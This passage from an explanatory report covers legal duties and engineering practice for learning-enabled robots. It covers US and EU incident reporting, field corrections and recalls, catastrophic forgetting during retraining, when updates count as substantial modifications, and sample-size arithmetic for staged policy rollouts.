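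Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a typical picking policy needs. It could become relevant if someone used a large general-purpose model to control a robot, but the reporting duty would fall on the model's developer.

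### The crushed hand under American rules

Suppose the version B robot from the earlier example crushes a worker's hand in an American warehouse on Monday, 1 March 2027. What the employer must tell OSHA depends on the treatment:

- If a hospital admits the worker for treatment that afternoon, the employer has 24 hours from learning of the admission to report it.
- If an emergency room treats the hand and sends the worker home, the employer only makes an entry in its injury log.
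- If the worker goes home and a hospital admits them for surgery on Wednesday, the employer again has no federal duty to report, because more than 24 hours have passed since the accident.

On Thursday, the maker replays the images and finds that the detector missed the hand. In Europe, it would have to tell the authorities immediately, but no general federal rule in the United States requires it to tell any agency. It should still warn its other customers, because courts in many states could hold it liable if the same fault injured somebody else. Once warned, those customers would have to address a recognised hazard under the general duty clause.

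Suppose version D breaks its owner's finger on the same Monday, and the owner emails the maker on Tuesday. CPSC presumes a fracture is a serious injury. If the owner sends the video and the maker finds on Thursday that the robot failed to stop, the maker has to report by Friday, 5 March. Without the video, the maker can investigate until about 16 March, after which CPSC presumes the maker knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. If the email makes the hazard clear, the maker has to report by Wednesday.

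If the warehouse and home robots use the same detector, Thursday's finding in the warehouse case is engineering information that the maker must also consider for the home robot. The maker might then have to report the home robot to CPSC before any owner has complained, even though it would still have no duty to report the warehouse robot that crushed the hand.

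## Correcting, retraining and updating robots in the field

Besides informing the authorities of a fault, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robots under Article 10(9) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation. A technician can replace a worn brake in an afternoon, but retraining a neural network may take weeks, and the maker has to keep people safe in the meantime.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall

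Suppose the learned person detector in version B misses people in dark uniforms. The maker can correct customers' robots by installing a better detector. In a withdrawal, a distributor with 20 boxed robots must not sell them until the faulty weights have been replaced. Software faults seldom require a recall, but this one might require one if the cameras are too poor for any detector to find dark clothing in a dim aisle.

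In the amended text of the AI Act published by Osborne Clarke, a recall includes taking an AI system out of service or disabling it, as well as getting it back from users. Under the Machinery Regulation, switching robots off remotely is only a temporary measure, because they still have the fault. American usage also differs, since the treadmill "recall" in the CPSC case was a software repair on a USB stick, which European machinery law would treat as a correction.

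For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. The annex does not define "correct" or specify who must be able to do it. It probably means that somebody must be able to change the robot's behaviour throughout its life. An emergency stop is probably not enough, because it leaves that behaviour unchanged and the annex deals with emergency stops separately. Changing the behaviour is difficult if new weights can come only from the maker's server, since some warehouses are offline and makers can go bankrupt. A robot that stores its last approved policy and lets a technician restore it on site comes closer to meeting the rule.

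### Measures for the first hours

| Measure | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robots | Ends their movement | Work stops too, and a stopped arm can still trap a hand |
| Lower the speed limit | Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to about a quarter | The detector still misses the same people |
| Restrict the tasks | Avoids known triggers, such as pressurised cans or busy aisles | Unknown triggers, and errors in the stock list |
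| Roll back to the previous policy | Restores behaviour with a known record, often within minutes | The old policy's own faults, and any fault that both versions share |
| Retrain | Can remove the cause | Takes time, needs new tests and may damage other skills |

Rolling back does not help with the dark-uniform fault if the detector has had only one version. The maker could stop the robots, then restart them only in aisles closed to staff while it retrains the detector. A lower speed limit would be a poor substitute, because the robots would still not stop for people they overlook. The lower limit might also make a learned policy drop more items, since the policy learned from demonstrations at normal speed.

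### How retraining can damage other skills

Engineers call the loss of old skills during new training "catastrophic forgetting". Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on real robot arms. They taught a vision-language-action model five single-arm tasks one after another, using only the new task's demonstrations each time, and scored the model from 0 to 100 on each task. Its average score at the end was 31.4, compared with a baseline of 86.9. Its score on the second task fell from 97.5 to zero.

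Mixing old demonstrations into the new training raised the average to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent a loss on average, provided training used them often. When only 5% of the training batches came from the old data, scores on earlier tasks still fell by 21 points on average.

A maker that retrains on all its data each month, as the Siemens team did after each round of collection, should avoid the worst of this, but it can still lose a skill. When Zhu and colleagues trained on all five tasks together, one task dropped from 100 to 33, but the average was 82.6, only slightly below the baseline, so a maker that checked only the average might have released the policy.

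*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Large pretrained models forgot much less than small policies trained from scratch, and replaying old data sometimes even improved earlier skills. Zhu and colleagues object that such studies use simulated tasks that resemble each other and may overlap with the pretraining data. Both papers nevertheless support keeping old data. Another precaution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA preserved much more of a model's abilities than full fine-tuning did, and its own results are consistent with that finding.

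Retraining can also destroy abilities that picking tests don't measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a vision-language model only on robot data cut its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image. Even guessing should score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in general image questions at a one-to-one ratio did not prevent the damage. If a robot uses the same model to move and to check a scene for hazards, the hazard check could fail even as picking improves.

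*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of installing robot updates without checking them first. The robot collected training data while it worked. It succeeded in 64.8% of simulated test runs with its original policy, and in 65.8% when it was retrained on a fixed schedule and every new version was installed. When the system chose when to train and tested each candidate first, it rejected 5 of 12 candidates and reached 73.8%. On one real task, the robot succeeded in 20% of tests with an unchecked update and 40% with the old policy. With only 20 tests of each, that difference could be chance, so the simulated results are the stronger evidence. Neither set of tests measured whether the updates made the robot more dangerous.

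### When an update is a substantial modification

An update can turn a robot into a new product in the eyes of the law. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens when somebody makes a "substantial modification", which requires a yes to all four of these questions:

1. Did somebody change the machine, physically or digitally, after it went on the market or into service?
2. Did the manufacturer neither foresee nor plan the change?
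3. Does the change create a new hazard or increase an existing risk?
4. Does it therefore require new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough?

Whoever makes such a modification must carry out a new conformity assessment. Under Recital 26 of the European Union's regulation, repairs and maintenance that do not affect compliance do not count as such modifications, and the modifier does not have to repeat tests on unaffected machines in a larger assembly.

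Monthly retraining in version C clearly meets the first condition but normally fails the second, because the maker planned it before the sale. The fourth condition is also narrow. If a new policy swings the arm further over the aisle and a lower speed limit is enough to control the added risk, the change is probably not substantial. If the policy holds heavy boxes far out while the base is driving, and the robot now needs a counterweight to keep it from tipping over, the change meets the fourth condition.

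Read literally, the second question is whether the maker foresaw the change, not whether it foresaw the danger. A planned update that unexpectedly makes the arm hit people would then not be a substantial modification, but the maker would still have to correct the robots under Article 10(9). An authority could argue that the maker had not really foreseen the update. The original risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseen updates, so a vague promise to "improve the software regularly" would be weak evidence of planning. A convincing plan would specify the tasks, speeds, loads and movement space within which the policy may change.

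Even when an update is not substantial, the maker has other duties for the robots it continues to sell. Article 10(4) requires it to take account of design changes in series production, so a robot sold with June's policy installed must itself meet the legal requirements. If a notified body has examined version B's detector, the maker must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity.

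Official guidance on correcting, retraining and updating robots in the field is still incomplete. According to IBF Solutions, one of the groups working on the Commission's guide is reviewing substantial modification, but the expert group has not yet approved a chapter on it.

### When an integrator fine-tunes the policy

Suppose an integrator trains the policy further on a customer's own goods. Its legal position depends on how it supplies the robot:

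- **It sells the finished robot under its own name.** It is the manufacturer anyway, however little training it does.
- **It distributes another company's robot.** Under Article 17, it becomes the manufacturer if its changes "might" affect compliance.
- **It fine-tunes a robot already working in a customer's warehouse, without having sold it.** Under Article 18, it becomes the manufacturer only if the modification is substantial.

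The threshold is much lower for a distributor than for an outside contractor, although both may run the same training script. An employer that fine-tunes its own robots faces the same threshold as the contractor. If the original maker supplies a fine-tuning tool and planned for customers to use it within set limits, training within those limits is not a substantial modification.

An integrator that becomes the new manufacturer needs to know how the original policy tends to fail. Because the machinery rules need not include Article 25 of the AI Act, the integrator should secure documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access in its contract before it starts training.

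### Changes planned before the sale

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both use the term "substantial modification" but define it differently. Under the AI Act, a change counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The change does not have to require a new guard, so the AI Act's test covers more unplanned changes than the Machinery Regulation's.

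Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after the sale are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance in the technical documentation. A policy that the maker retrains on a server and ships frozen may not "continue to learn" in this sense. The maker can still benefit from planning updates, because the general definition of substantial modification already excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment.

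Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broader initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. Schnurr treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a grey area. The paper also describes a hospital where a planned update to one AI system changes the scores that other systems rely on, so that a warning system performs worse even though nobody has changed it. A picking robot could have the same problem if a new policy makes it hold boxes in front of the person detector's camera. The maker should therefore test the detector again even when only the policy has changed.

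For machinery, the delegated acts due by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rule that instructions for use list any changes planned in advance. The mandate for these acts does not include the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification or its special rule for systems that keep learning. Unless the Commission finds another way to add them, the Machinery Regulation's four conditions will still determine when version B needs a new assessment.

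### Learning on the robot

Some robots could change their own weights while they work. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation does not forbid this, but it requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". These requirements apply to all control systems, whether or not they count as "self-evolving".

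In version A, the robot may learn a better way to grip bags, provided it cannot alter the scanner's zones or the limits on speed and range. In version B, a detector that learns from its users is much harder to justify. If workers pressed "false alarm" whenever the robot stopped for a trolley, the detector might gradually learn to ignore low shapes, including a kneeling person. Nearly any change to a detector's weights could make it miss a person, so it is safer to train a copy elsewhere and install it only after testing.

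The ban covers changes by "operators", which the annex defines to include people who install, adjust or maintain the machine, so it could cover an integrator who fine-tunes a detector on site. It applies less clearly when the maker's engineers retrain the detector on a server, where the rules on planned changes and conformity matter more.

Training on a server can also create a feedback loop. If the maker lets the detector label the fleet's images, every image in which it misses a person becomes an example of an empty aisle, and the next version learns to repeat the mistake. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce such feedback loops, and the delegated acts must reflect this rule. For version B, the independent radar and human reviewers can supply labels that do not depend on the detector.

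### Releasing a new policy in stages

A maker can limit the damage from a bad update with a procedure in five steps:

1. Freeze a test set of past incidents and near misses before training begins.
2. Test the new policy on these cases and on every skill the old policy had.
3. Install it on a few robots and keep the old policy on others at the same site.
4. Compare the rates of failures and safety events.
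5. Expand to more robots, or roll back.

The maker must keep the test cases out of the training data, or the network may pass only because it has learned those scenes. The maker can test a new detector on stored images, but a new policy may move the arm differently, so testing it requires rebuilding the scene, either in simulation or with real objects and a dummy.

Simulated tests need checking as well. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined the software that decides whether a simulated robot has succeeded, and found that it counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Correcting these errors changed more individual verdicts than the overall success rate suggested, because the changes partly cancelled out. The policies' rankings stayed the same, so a maker could still use such a test to choose between policies. But people should review the individual runs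 before anyone relies on the test to show that an old fault has gone.

The few robots in the third step work among real staff, so the exclusion for research machines probably does not cover them, and the new policy must be safe enough for general use before the trial starts.

How long the trial lasts depends on what the maker wants to detect. Suppose the old policy fails in 2% of runs, and the maker wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one fails in 4%, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of runs for each policy is:

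n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

On average, the old policy would fail about 23 times in these runs and the worse one about 46 times. If five robots in a warehouse use each policy and each robot does 30 runs an hour, the trial takes less than eight hours. The formula treats the runs as independent, but runs on the same day at the same site may not be, so a trial over several days and sites would be more reliable.

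*RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing between versions of a policy, used 30 real runs for each version and task, for a total of 1,800 runs. A policy that fails 4% of the time has a 29% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

Safety events take much longer to compare because they are rarer. Suppose an unexpected contact near a person happens once in 10,000 runs with the old policy. Detecting a doubling takes about 235,000 runs with each policy:

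| Robots on each policy | Time to detect a doubling from 2% to 4% | Time to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 hours | Nearly 5 months |
| 100 | 23 minutes | 5 working days |

With five robots on each policy, version C's monthly cycle would replace the new policy long before the maker could tell how it compares with the old one. Testing the new policy on half the fleet could settle this within a week, but many more people would then work beside robots whose policy might be worse. A reasonable compromise is to start with five robots, check task failures and the distances the arm keeps from people, and move to half the fleet only if both look normal. Even then, the maker would learn little about injuries, because each new policy restarts the injury-free count.

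The maker should write down the conditions for a rollback before the trial, when nobody yet has an interest in keeping the new policy. Zhang and colleagues adopt a candidate policy only if its overall success stays within a set margin of the old policy's and skills gained in earlier updates have not declined by more than a set margin. They discard a candidate that the robot has used too little to judge. They also score the new policy on its own attempts, because the old policy or a script may complete a task after the new one has failed. In a warehouse, a policy's mistakes can also go unnoticed when the scanner stops the arm in time, which is another reason to compare protective stops between policies.

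After a rollback, other software may still reflect the rejected policy. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a planning program records what the policy does badly, and after a rollback these notes would wrongly lead it to avoid using the restored policy. The system therefore marks the notes as unverified after every policy change. A warehouse robot's alarm thresholds and its list of items that the policy cannot pick may need to be marked in the same way.
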